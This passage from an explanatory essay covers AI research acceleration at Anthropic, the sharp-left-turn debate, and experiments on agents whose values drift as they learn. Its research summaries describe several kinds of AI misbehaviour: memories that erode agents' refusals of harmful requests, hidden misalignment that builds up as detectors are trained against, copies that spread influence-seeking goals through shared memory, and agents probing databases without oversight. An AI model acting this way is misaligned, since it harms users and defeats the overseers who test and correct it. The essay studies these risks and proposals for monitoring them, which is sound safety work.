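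Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and did not yet replace them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

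Employees described much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted an earlier figure of 4. Taken literally, that figure would mean AI assistance was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

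Counting code has similar problems. In July, a METR staff member listed reasons the volume of code at Anthropic could overstate the value of the work: AI systems write longer programs than people do, some of the code would never have been worth a person's time, and researchers may enjoy producing code they do not need.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe how far they rested on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive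 and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR's summary, translated into German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has at times understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

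### Epoch AI's index

Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes for released models from all companies. Anthropic's version also covers its unreleased models, so the two indexes can differ for the same period.

A single new record on the public index would be weak evidence of faster progress. If the best score has been rising by 12 points a year, a model that beats the old record by 5 points has added five months of progress at that pace. One or two models above a trend line are not enough to show that the line has become steeper. Mowshowitz notes that, judging by the public models alone, Anthropic's Mythos could have been a single step up, with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

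The two indexes can also disagree without either being wrong. Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company, so it can steepen when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, even if neither changes pace. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in company revenues. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. The choice of models also matters. When Epoch AI examined whether capabilities had accelerated, it repeated the analysis with different selections, such as only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies.

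### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A better AI speeds up research, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. A simple equation compares the two effects:

time for the next doubling of ability = time for the last doubling × *h* / *s*

Here *s* is how many times faster research goes after ability doubles, and *h* is how many times as much work the next doubling takes. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the following ones take:

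| Effect of each doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research 2 times as fast, next doubling 1.5 times as hard | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Research 2 times as fast, next doubling 2 times as hard | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Research 1.5 times as fast, next doubling 2 times as hard | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |

In the first row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Some limit must stop this, but the equation does not determine when. In the last row, AI still helps with the research, but the feedback loop weakens. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models that predict many years of progress compressed into months. In this equation, that requires *s* to stay above *h* for several doublings.

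Limited computing power keeps *s* low, because researchers need it to run experiments no matter how quickly they think of them. The METR staff member guessed in July that the overall pace of Anthropic's research would double only when its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If that relation holds at other levels, doubling their productivity speeds up research by a factor of about 1.5. The loop would then accelerate if each doubling of ability were 1.3 times as hard as the last, but fade if it were 1.6 times as hard. More chips would add to progress in either case.

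The same relation can be used to check the employees' answers. If all the researchers were 12 times as productive, research would go about 4 times as fast, which is above METR's range.

Work that AI cannot do also limits the loop. If AI systems did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most 5 times as fast. Automating half of the remaining work would raise the limit to 10. The last steps of automation can therefore matter more than the first ones. But progress can speed up substantially before a company reaches those last steps. METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February 2026 risk report.

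We can't tell from the estimate of doubled progress which row of the table Anthropic is in. METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns, so the result is some evidence that *s* exceeded *h* over the past year. But it could also come from a single change, such as most researchers adopting capable AI assistants at about the same time. Progress would then continue at twice the old pace without getting any faster. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Repeating the measurement over the next few models would be more informative, since a ratio that stayed near 2 would suggest a one-time gain, while one that kept rising would suggest a self-reinforcing loop.

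An accelerating loop of this kind still differs from the process Soares described, in which a system gains much of its ability outside gradient descent. At Anthropic, AI systems help find better ways to train, but each new model still gets most of its ability from gradient descent. Developers can shape and test that model's behaviour before it does further research, and they can pause between models. But if progress were twice as fast as before, then by the end of a six-month safety study, the newest models would be ahead of the ones it examined by what used to be a year of progress.

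## Whether alignment survives continued learning

A system could meet all five conditions, become far more capable, and still pursue what its developers intend. A sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail as ability spreads. Researchers disagree about whether it would fail at least as much as they disagree about the growth in ability, partly because some picture a model that has finished training and faces an unfamiliar situation, while others picture one that has kept learning for months.

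### Goals as a free parameter

Soares compares effective ways of thinking to an attractor well, a basin that objects roll into from many starting points, because many kinds of training produce them. For example, people who count apples, sheep or coins all arrive at the same arithmetic. In his picture, the well does not determine what the system is trying to achieve, and no second well pulls the system's goals towards what the developers want.

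In the argument's second step, better thinking undermines the restraints that developers trained into the system. Suppose a system accepts shutdown out of habit. Once it can plan well, it can work out that it will achieve less of nearly any goal if it is switched off. The habit then conflicts with the rest of its planning, and Soares expects the habit to disappear, much as a child's mistakes in addition do once the child understands the general rules.

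*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later essay by someone at Goodfire AI, gives a more practical version. Suppose a flaw in the training data teaches a model that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When the model uses a wrong logarithm to simulate a bridge, the simulation fails, and the model looks for the error and fixes it. Suppose also that the people rating its answers slightly preferred flattery, so the model learned to value both being nice and making people depend on it. The model may notice the second desire, but no failed simulation will show that the desire is a mistake, so whether the model gets rid of it depends on its other desires.

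The essay adds that developers rarely reward exactly what they think they are rewarding. A model still becomes more capable in a flawed training environment, because it has to think well to cope with the flaw. But it can easily learn the wrong goal from the same flaw.

The essay acknowledges one important exception. If a model firmly wanted to have the values its developers intended, then misunderstanding those values would be a factual error, and better thinking would help correct it. Alignment could then improve along with ability. But developers would first have to instil that desire strongly enough to outweigh the model's other desires, and according to the essay, there is no reason to expect this by default.

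*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay, locates the failure in training itself. Early in reinforcement learning, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goal. A more unified agent would score higher, so gradient descent moves the network towards one. The review argues that such an agent stores its goals differently, and that nothing in the gradient transfers the old goals to it.

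For example, suppose the loose collection roughly pursues the developers' goals and scores 80. A unified agent with the same goals would score 95, and so would one that cared only about its score. Training favours both agents over the collection, but favours neither agent over the other because they score the same.

This version doesn't need an inner learner, and the change would happen while developers could still test the network. It is also speculative, since the reviewer admits not understanding the problem well and cites no experiment. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so a network that already represents the developers' goals might be closer to an agent that shares them. Nobody has shown how strong that effect would be.

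### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he replaces it with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. Ev gives them brains that learn over a lifetime, and drives to guide that learning, such as pain from injury and pleasure from eating sugar. She tests groups of them in the Africa of the time and adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone until 2025.

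When Ev returns, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and hormones to avoid pregnancy. They eat ice cream and explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving home. Hardly anyone would pay their life savings to become a sperm donor, although this would serve Ev's purpose very well. The drives still work as she designed them, but people's discoveries have created options that did not exist during her tests, so the same drives now lead to different behaviour. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift.

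The story leaves out natural selection. Ev stands for a team of programmers, the drives stand for the reward function they write, and a person's lifetime of learning stands for the training of an AI. Pope's point about how much learning evolution wasted therefore doesn't affect the story, which requires only that people keep making discoveries and that the designer stay away for a long time.

Pope has another objection to human analogies that does bear on it. Modern people learned from the modern environment from birth, rather than moving into it after growing up in the ancient one, so comparing them with ancient people means comparing two separate training runs. This is a good reason not to expect a model with frozen weights to change the way humanity did. It is less reassuring about a system that keeps learning after release, because that system is still being trained while it is deployed.

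In Byrnes's summary, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be pleased, because humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through space. Byrnes replies that the story doesn't specify what Ev ultimately wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might see it as a success or as a catastrophe. He claims only that the outcome would surprise her. So the story is better evidence that open-ended learning is hard to predict than that it ends badly.

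Developers also have tools that Ev lacked, such as spot checks, ways to inspect a network's internal workings, and the ability to step in. If she had visited once every 20 years, she would have had 5,000 chances to adjust the drives. But many of the surprises, including the drugs and video games, would have appeared only at the last few visits, so she could have learned little about them from a long record of good behaviour.

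Byrnes thinks this kind of supervision would make a big difference, but he expects people eventually to build systems that learn without a person involved at every step. He is unsure whether such a system's good motives would last. Developers could also make a concept such as human flourishing the AI's explicit goal, but that goal would have to survive endless new ideas and options. Overall, he leans towards pessimism. He says developers could avoid the problem by giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to want, as people do with the next generation. That would mean giving up on alignment in the sense of following the developers' intentions.

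### The case that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The essay starts from a remark in a paper on reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an output and so provide scores for reinforcement learning. The paper conjectured that reward models usually generalize better than the models they score. Millidge gives five reasons to expect this:

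- A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, and it works well without much training effort.
- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can simply assume it is bad. No such simple rule tells a system how to act effectively when it is uncertain.
- Checking is generally easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs.
- People often fail to get what they want, but they seldom mistake a bad outcome for a good one.
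- Children know what they want long before they can bring it about.

Byrnes uses himself as an example. He does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned preferences like this could apply them to plans that nobody can yet carry out.

The argument is a good answer to the fear that capable systems will misunderstand human values, but Soares's worry is that a system can understand those values without acting on them. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that acts partly from trained habit.

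The essay also accepts that a model optimized hard against a reward model can find weaknesses in it. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) describes language models that were trained too long against a fixed reward model and began using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". A reward model can therefore judge ordinary outputs well but fail on outputs that exploit its mistakes, and more capable systems will be better at finding those mistakes.

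Pope argues from engineering experience. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI (in which a model revises answers according to written principles), rewards for sound reasoning steps, and tests that models write for other models. The advances include the Chinchilla scaling laws, arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, more efficient communication between chips, repeated training on high-quality text, retrieval from a database, and a possible replacement for attention.

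For example, developers who had worked out how to use human feedback on models trained under the older scaling laws could expect much the same methods to work under Chinchilla's. Adding retrieval might upset some settings and make the system harder to analyse, but Pope expects ordinary engineering to solve such problems. The inventors of these advances had not even tried to keep them compatible with alignment techniques. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new architecture may need new ones. The essay also proposes choosing a capability advance and an alignment technique at random from its lists and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

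The 88 pairs are predictions about compatibility, not test results. Most of the eleven advances make training cheaper, more stable or more efficient, and none lets a model keep learning from its work after release. Pope considers AIs that refine their own training data a riskier case, because models get their values mostly from data and repeated rounds of refinement could move them away from human values. Pope still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. Pope is less confident about longer-term effects.

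Newer evidence supports Millidge and Pope on generalization from training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 alignment-related tests than a comparison model given the same amount of training. If the added data had made no difference, we would expect it to do better on about 26 or 27. Even when the added data came only from conversations about health, the model improved on tests of deception and cheating in other subjects.

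The OpenAI researchers also tried to undo the effect by training the model on bad medical advice. Its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some of this resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general. The harmful training also happened only once, while a deployed system might learn from its work every day for a year.

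### Three ways a learning system's values could change

The 2026 series of posts on continual learning describes three ways a system's values could change after release. The first, described in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, is that developers lose control over the training data. Before release, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the system learns from whatever work people give it, and mostly learns to succeed at that work.

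The series compares this to how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. One research team has already trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI wrote it. Such work can produce a dishonest agent even if nobody involved wants one. Researchers cannot reliably predict how far a lesson from one job will spread to others.

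Reflection could also change an agent's values. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a person who starts with common-sense morality may become a utilitarian and care mainly about total welfare. This may lead the person to care about animals, which many people would welcome. But an extreme form of utilitarianism, concerned only with suffering, could recommend killing everyone to end it.

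An AI might reflect on its goals because two of them conflict, as when the most helpful answer would be harmful. It might also reflect because human preferences are unclear in some situation, or because it has changed its mind about a basic concept such as consciousness. Developers sometimes encourage reflection too. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach values it endorses after careful thought.

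The series acknowledges that other researchers doubt that agents will question their highest goals. Karnofsky and Soares disagree on a related point, whether research requires so much reflection. If agents do question their goals, continual learning changes what happens next, because an agent with a memory can store its conclusions and reason from them later.

Values could also spread from one copy of a model to another. This already happens indirectly, as some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other conversations. If copies shared a memory, values could spread between them without people passing anything on.

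The researcher Alex Mallen argues that such spread would favour a dangerous goal, lasting influence. A copy with that goal has a reason to shape what later copies want, while a copy that cares only about finishing its current task does not. If one copy in 1,000 had such a goal and wrote persuasive notes, the other 999 might read them the next morning. An agent that stores everything it has learned as text could also reproduce its personality elsewhere by copying a few files, without access to the model's weights.

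The three routes can reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a habit of pleasing customers no matter what, decide after reflection that pleasing people is its real purpose, and record this conclusion in the shared memory. The series presents the three routes as plausible mechanisms, and experiments have so far tested the first much more thoroughly than the other two.

### Experiments on agents that learn from their own work

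*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement leads to harmful behaviour. The paper examines changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In the clearest memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and wrote down the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with these strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

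A second experiment covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote 40 histories showing which past actions had earned good feedback, and gave each to an agent along with a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed what had worked before against the interests of users or others. In one case, an agent offered reassurance to a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. The researchers had designed the histories to encourage this behavior, so the figure does not estimate how often it would happen with real memories, though they saw similar results in simulated conversations.

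The researchers also tested models whose weights had changed. The Absolute Zero models, which improve by solving puzzles they write themselves, became less safe after this training. The researchers tested safety every ten steps in two 200-step runs and found a clear downward trend. But several of these models started as base models and had little safety training to lose, so the result is better evidence that self-training does not create restraint than that it destroys strong alignment.

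Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, isolated the effect of memory more carefully by giving seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks and leaving the weights unchanged. One of their two memory systems, ReasoningBank, had made agents more successful at ordinary work. With the memories added, all seven models carried out harmful requests more often.

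A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so for five of the models the researchers replaced the memories with an equal length of extra instructions. These are the percentages of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out:

| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
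| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. The memories recorded how to get tasks done but not when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o less safe. In tests over time, safety fell early and did not recover, and it fell further in runs of more than 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues then read through the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In household tasks, 18 to 39 percent of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the agent formatted its commands better. It had apparently been willing to do the harmful task before but had written the commands incorrectly. These cases reflect a gain in ability more than a loss of alignment. When the memories also included harmful tasks the agent had refused, it behaved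 more safely but began to refuse harmless requests too.

The experiments show that learning from ordinary success can weaken restraint. Soares predicted that agents would acquire goals of their own and hide them, which the experiments do not show. When the weights stayed fixed, the developers could also undo the damage by deleting the memories.

Some evidence also comes from groups of agents. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents in a closed society that at first refused dangerous instructions but later went along with them, calling the plans "academic exploration". The paper compares this to entropy, the tendency of physical systems to become disordered unless something from outside maintains their order.

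Clymer and colleagues find a weakness in the same comparison. Alignment may be a very specific state that random changes tend to destroy, but developers would notice and correct most kinds of misalignment. A system would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also a very specific state. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were many more ways of being secretly misaligned than of being aligned, and if training could move a system from alignment to hidden misalignment without a drop in performance. The researchers know of no experiments that test this.

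They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent had its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step, and some would be detectable if they did. The simulation removed the misaligned agents it could detect and replaced them with aligned ones whose traits came from the current population. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The decline slowed because the agents most likely to become misaligned were usually caught first. When fewer agents started with a low chance of becoming misaligned, the aligned share fell much faster.

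Based on the evidence so far, they think drift is probably not inevitable for current language-model agents. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be honest or harmless, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. They are less sure about more powerful systems, which may become better at hiding their goals.

### Why testing before release may not be enough

Safety testing usually assumes that people will use the same model the developers tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then keeps updating its weights. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that objections usually come from legitimate users and gradually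 refuses less. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model in use, even though nobody attacked it.

Testers could give a model an artificial memory before release to see how it would behave after months of work. But a real memory contains long chains of events in which each depends on earlier ones, and according to the continual-learning series, testers probably could not imitate these well. The series also predicts that removing dangerous material from pretraining data will become less useful, because an agent that keeps learning may come across the same material later.

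*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves at one moment. Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At regular intervals they would pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and behaviour. They could then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts whether a deployed system is heading towards dangerous behaviour, based on its current state and upcoming inputs.

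Forecasts might fail if learning systems are chaotic, as the weather is. Suppose the difference between two nearly identical copies of a system doubles every ten sessions. A difference of one part in 1,000 would then grow about a thousandfold in 100 sessions and make the forecast useless. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 sessions.

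Simulations could also miss a rare path to bad behaviour. If one user history in 10,000 led to it, 500 simulated histories would have about a 95 percent chance of missing it, but a million real users would produce about 100 such cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not know how common either problem is, and they recommend starting with experiments on systems that already have memory.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues) proves a stricter limit for systems whose weights change. Two networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same further training. So no test based only on a model's answers, however long, can guarantee how the model will behave after an update. The researchers also produced language models that passed standard safety tests and then answered harmful requests after a single update on harmless data.

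Those models were trained specifically to behave this way, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models do. The proof shows that answer-based tests cannot provide a guarantee, but they may still be useful evidence about typical models. Developers who want more assurance have to examine the weights or the update method, or test the model again after it has changed.

### Keeping a learning system aligned

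Earlier test results would be more relevant if developers limited how far a system can move from the version they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum measurable distance, running new tests whenever a system exceeds it, and keeping detailed logs of what the system learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest an automatic pause or rollback when a monitor can no longer predict the system well. Choosing the distance is difficult because a small change to the weights can alter behaviour a great deal, while an agent can add thousands of facts about a company without any change in its values.

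Readable updates make this easier. If an agent stores its lessons in plain language, another model can search them for new goals, and developers can delete a bad entry. Weight updates are much harder to inspect. But in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the memories that made agents less safe were each harmless on their own, so a reviewer who looked only for dangerous entries would have approved them all. Developers also need to test how the agent behaves with its whole memory.

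For systems that learn through their weights, developers could filter out training examples that would move the model furthest from its safety training, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) does. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety collapsed after small further changes to the weights if the model had been trained on examples with large gradients. Training on examples with moderate gradients left it about as robust as the original.

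The continual-learning series also suggests repeating character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values. A company might do a small amount every day before putting the updated model back into use. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on a few traits improved behaviour in many other areas, which makes this approach more promising. Continual learning could even help, because developers could correct a new kind of mistake soon after it appeared instead of waiting for the next release.

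Repeated correction can also select for problems that the developers' tests miss. In a second simulation by Clymer and colleagues, training rewarded a model when a detector within the model judged it to be aligned. Each correction made the model more aligned but made the detector slightly less reliable, and hidden misalignment gradually accumulated. The researchers note that damaging a detector in a real network might also damage useful abilities, which could limit the effect. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training and improving their tests over time.

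Regular retesting takes a lot of computing time if every user's copy of a model learns separately. If a full set of tests takes 100 hours of a model's running time, testing every copy once a week would add about 60 percent to the running time of copies that work around the clock. Testing a random 1 percent of copies each week would add only 0.6 percent overall, but it would miss most of the rare failures. If all the copies shared one memory, a single set of tests could cover them all.

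Limits on learning may also make AI systems less capable. The continual-learning series suggests that small, readable updates could be enough for most office work, while the hardest research might require large changes to the weights. According to the series, companies would plausibly keep systems that learn through large changes mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them to the public. The systems with the least predictable values would then be doing some of the most difficult research inside the companies that build them.

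## Which training setups meet the conditions

The systems that learn most freely may stay inside AI companies for some time, but developers already use several simpler setups. These differ a lot in which of the five conditions they meet. The table grades seven setups. "Met" means ordinary systems of that kind clearly satisfy the condition, "partly met" means they satisfy it weakly or only for some tasks, and "undisclosed" means the answer depends on facts companies have not published. No author has graded setups this way, and several of the marks are debatable.

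| Setup | Speed | Retention | Selection | Self-revision | Weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fixed text | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Partly met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Long agent runs with fixed weights | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Deployed agents with lasting notes | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
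| Scheduled or online weight updates from deployment | Not met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Fleets of agents sharing memory | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Undisclosed |
| AI-run research that trains the next model | Not met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Undisclosed |

During pretraining, a model can pick up a document's names and notation in a single pass, so the speed condition is partly met. The rest of the process works against a sharp left turn, because the model keeps nothing in its context from one document to the next, the developers fix the text in advance, and gradient descent corrects the model on every token it predicts. Pope's argument is strongest for pretraining. The retention mark would change if someone found that a large network carried memory between documents, as Titans would if its operators stopped resetting its memory.

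Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds reliable selection, but what the model works out in its context still disappears after each episode. The Absolute Zero models choose their own practice puzzles, which is a mild form of self-revision, but most systems of this kind don't. How these systems rate on supervision depends on how long an episode lasts. A model that gets a score after ten minutes of work is corrected often, while one that gets a single score after a month-long project could learn a great deal, some of it bad, before any correction. Developers could settle this for their own systems by publishing how long their episodes last.

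Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a good example of a long run with fixed weights, from October 2026. Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, using feedback from an automated evaluator to improve each attempt, with no human input between rounds. Some of its circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. The circuits improved, but this doesn't show that the model became a better designer. Anthropic could test that by giving the model a new problem at the end of the run and comparing it with a fresh copy. If the experienced copy did much better, this setup would rate higher on both speed and retention, at least until the run ended.

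Deployed agents may soon work on their own for even longer. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, can use more than 4,000 connected apps, and pursue a user's goals between conversations. Supervision can fail for long periods. AI Central also reports that other OpenAI agents had been probing online databases, including Australia's national healthcare database, on their own since at least March. This is evidence about conduct rather than learning, but if an agent's actions can go unnoticed for months, its learning could too.

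If an agent's notes take half a year to make it slightly better, upgrading to the next model will usually improve it more. Anthropic released a model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days over the summer, according to the journalist Mark Sullivan (2026) in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*. Many of these were cheaper versions of existing models, and the time between entirely new flagship models hardly changed. The speed and retention marks would rise to "met" if an agent kept improving for months on the same model and gained more than an upgrade would have given it.

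Cursor is the clearest shipped example of weight updates from deployment. It retrains Composer every few hours and, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), updates its Tab model several times a day. The changes last, so this setup meets the retention condition. It does not meet the speed condition, because the outer optimizer makes the updates, and a faster schedule gives it more chances to correct the model. Users' reactions help separate good suggestions from bad ones, but they are a poor guide to whether code will cause trouble next year. The last two marks would change if a model chose its own training examples and its updates went live without tests. Networks in which several parts learn at once could also be harder to supervise. The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that they can get "really hard to control", since nobody knows which part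 caused a mistake.

A fleet with a shared memory learns the same way as a single agent with notes, but from more experience, so most of its marks are the same. The supervision mark is different because the largest fleets work inside AI companies. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human workday, Sullivan reports. Even if those are eight-hour days, staff who did nothing but watch could have followed only about a third of the work. Automated monitors can cover more, but the figure doesn't show how much of the work was checked. It would be useful for companies to disclose the share of shared-memory entries that a person or a monitor reviewed before other agents used them.

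In AI-run research, discoveries survive in the company's code and in the next model, which then helps with further research. Anthropic says that in August Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development and took part in more than 90 percent. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but the speed condition is not met, because when an AI finds a better training method, gradient descent can also add more ability, so the inner and outer processes speed up together. The selection and self-revision conditions are partly met, because AI systems test many of the ideas but people still lead most of the work. METR's published findings do not establish how long projects led by Claude run before a researcher reviews them.

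These marks would change most if a company no longer needed its human researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The self-revision condition would then be met, and supervision would depend entirely on what the company chose to check.

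### A system designed to control its own learning

In all seven setups, people make most of the decisions about training. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose an architecture that would make many of these decisions itself. They argue that AI companies have outsourced learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose what to reward and order the stages of training. A toddler can learn about a new toy without such experts by trying things at random, copying another child, following a parent's instructions or imagining what the toy could do, and can switch between these at any moment.

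The proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns from observation by predicting parts of its input, as a language model does with text. It handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what to look at and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns from action. It tries to maximize its expected total reward,

*J* = E[Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

where *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* at time *t*, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This kind of learning can find solutions nobody has thought of, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts.

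Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict the results of an action, so System B needs fewer real attempts. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring places it still predicts poorly. System B can collect better data for System A, for instance by turning a camera towards something unfamiliar.

System M opens and closes the connections among System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. It does this based on a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty and, in a robot, battery level. Suppose a household robot enters a kitchen it has never seen. System A's predictions are poor, so System M switches System A to learning and System B to exploration. As the errors shrink, System M switches System B to its assigned task, such as clearing the table. At night, System M disconnects the motors and replays the day's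 episodes, and both systems learn from them.

Dupoux and colleagues would design System M, which does not learn during the robot's life, through an outer loop modelled on evolution. A set of parameters *φ* acts as the genome, specifying the initial state of Systems A and B and the fixed rules of System M. The agent then lives a simulated life in which only A and B learn. At the end, a human-written fitness function scores the whole life, and the outer loop adjusts *φ*, so each life provides one data point for the outer loop. The outer loop would need millions of lives, each containing millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion.

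This proposal is close to the setup Pope said no sensible developer would copy. It has a deliberately built inner learner that takes at least a million steps for every step of the outer loop, and the outer loop makes no corrections until the agent's life is over. The inner rewards, such as curiosity, need not refer to human values. A million is still far below Pope's estimate of 1.2 billion for a human brain, and what an agent learns in one simulated life is lost when the next begins. But the proposal also covers learning from communication, and agents that kept teaching one another after release could add the cultural transmission that Pope considers decisive.

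In principle, such a system could meet the speed, retention and weak supervision conditions. Selection would depend on whether signals like uncertainty can distinguish a good idea from a merely surprising one. Self-revision would be limited because the agent could not rewrite System M. This would also give developers a fixed component to inspect, and the paper suggests auditing it and keeping the ability to intervene in it. The researchers recognise the risk in their analogy with animals, which evolved to reproduce but act on substitutes such as play and exploration that sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm.

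According to the paper, fully autonomous learning across many subjects is probably decades away. The resources the outer loop requires make this plausible for the paper's own design, but another route may be faster. Human researchers and engineers currently do System M's job, as the paper observes. When Claude leads part of Anthropic's research, it may take over some of that job without any new architecture. A controller made of AI researchers would not be fixed, because each new model would change it.

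### What companies have shipped and what they expect

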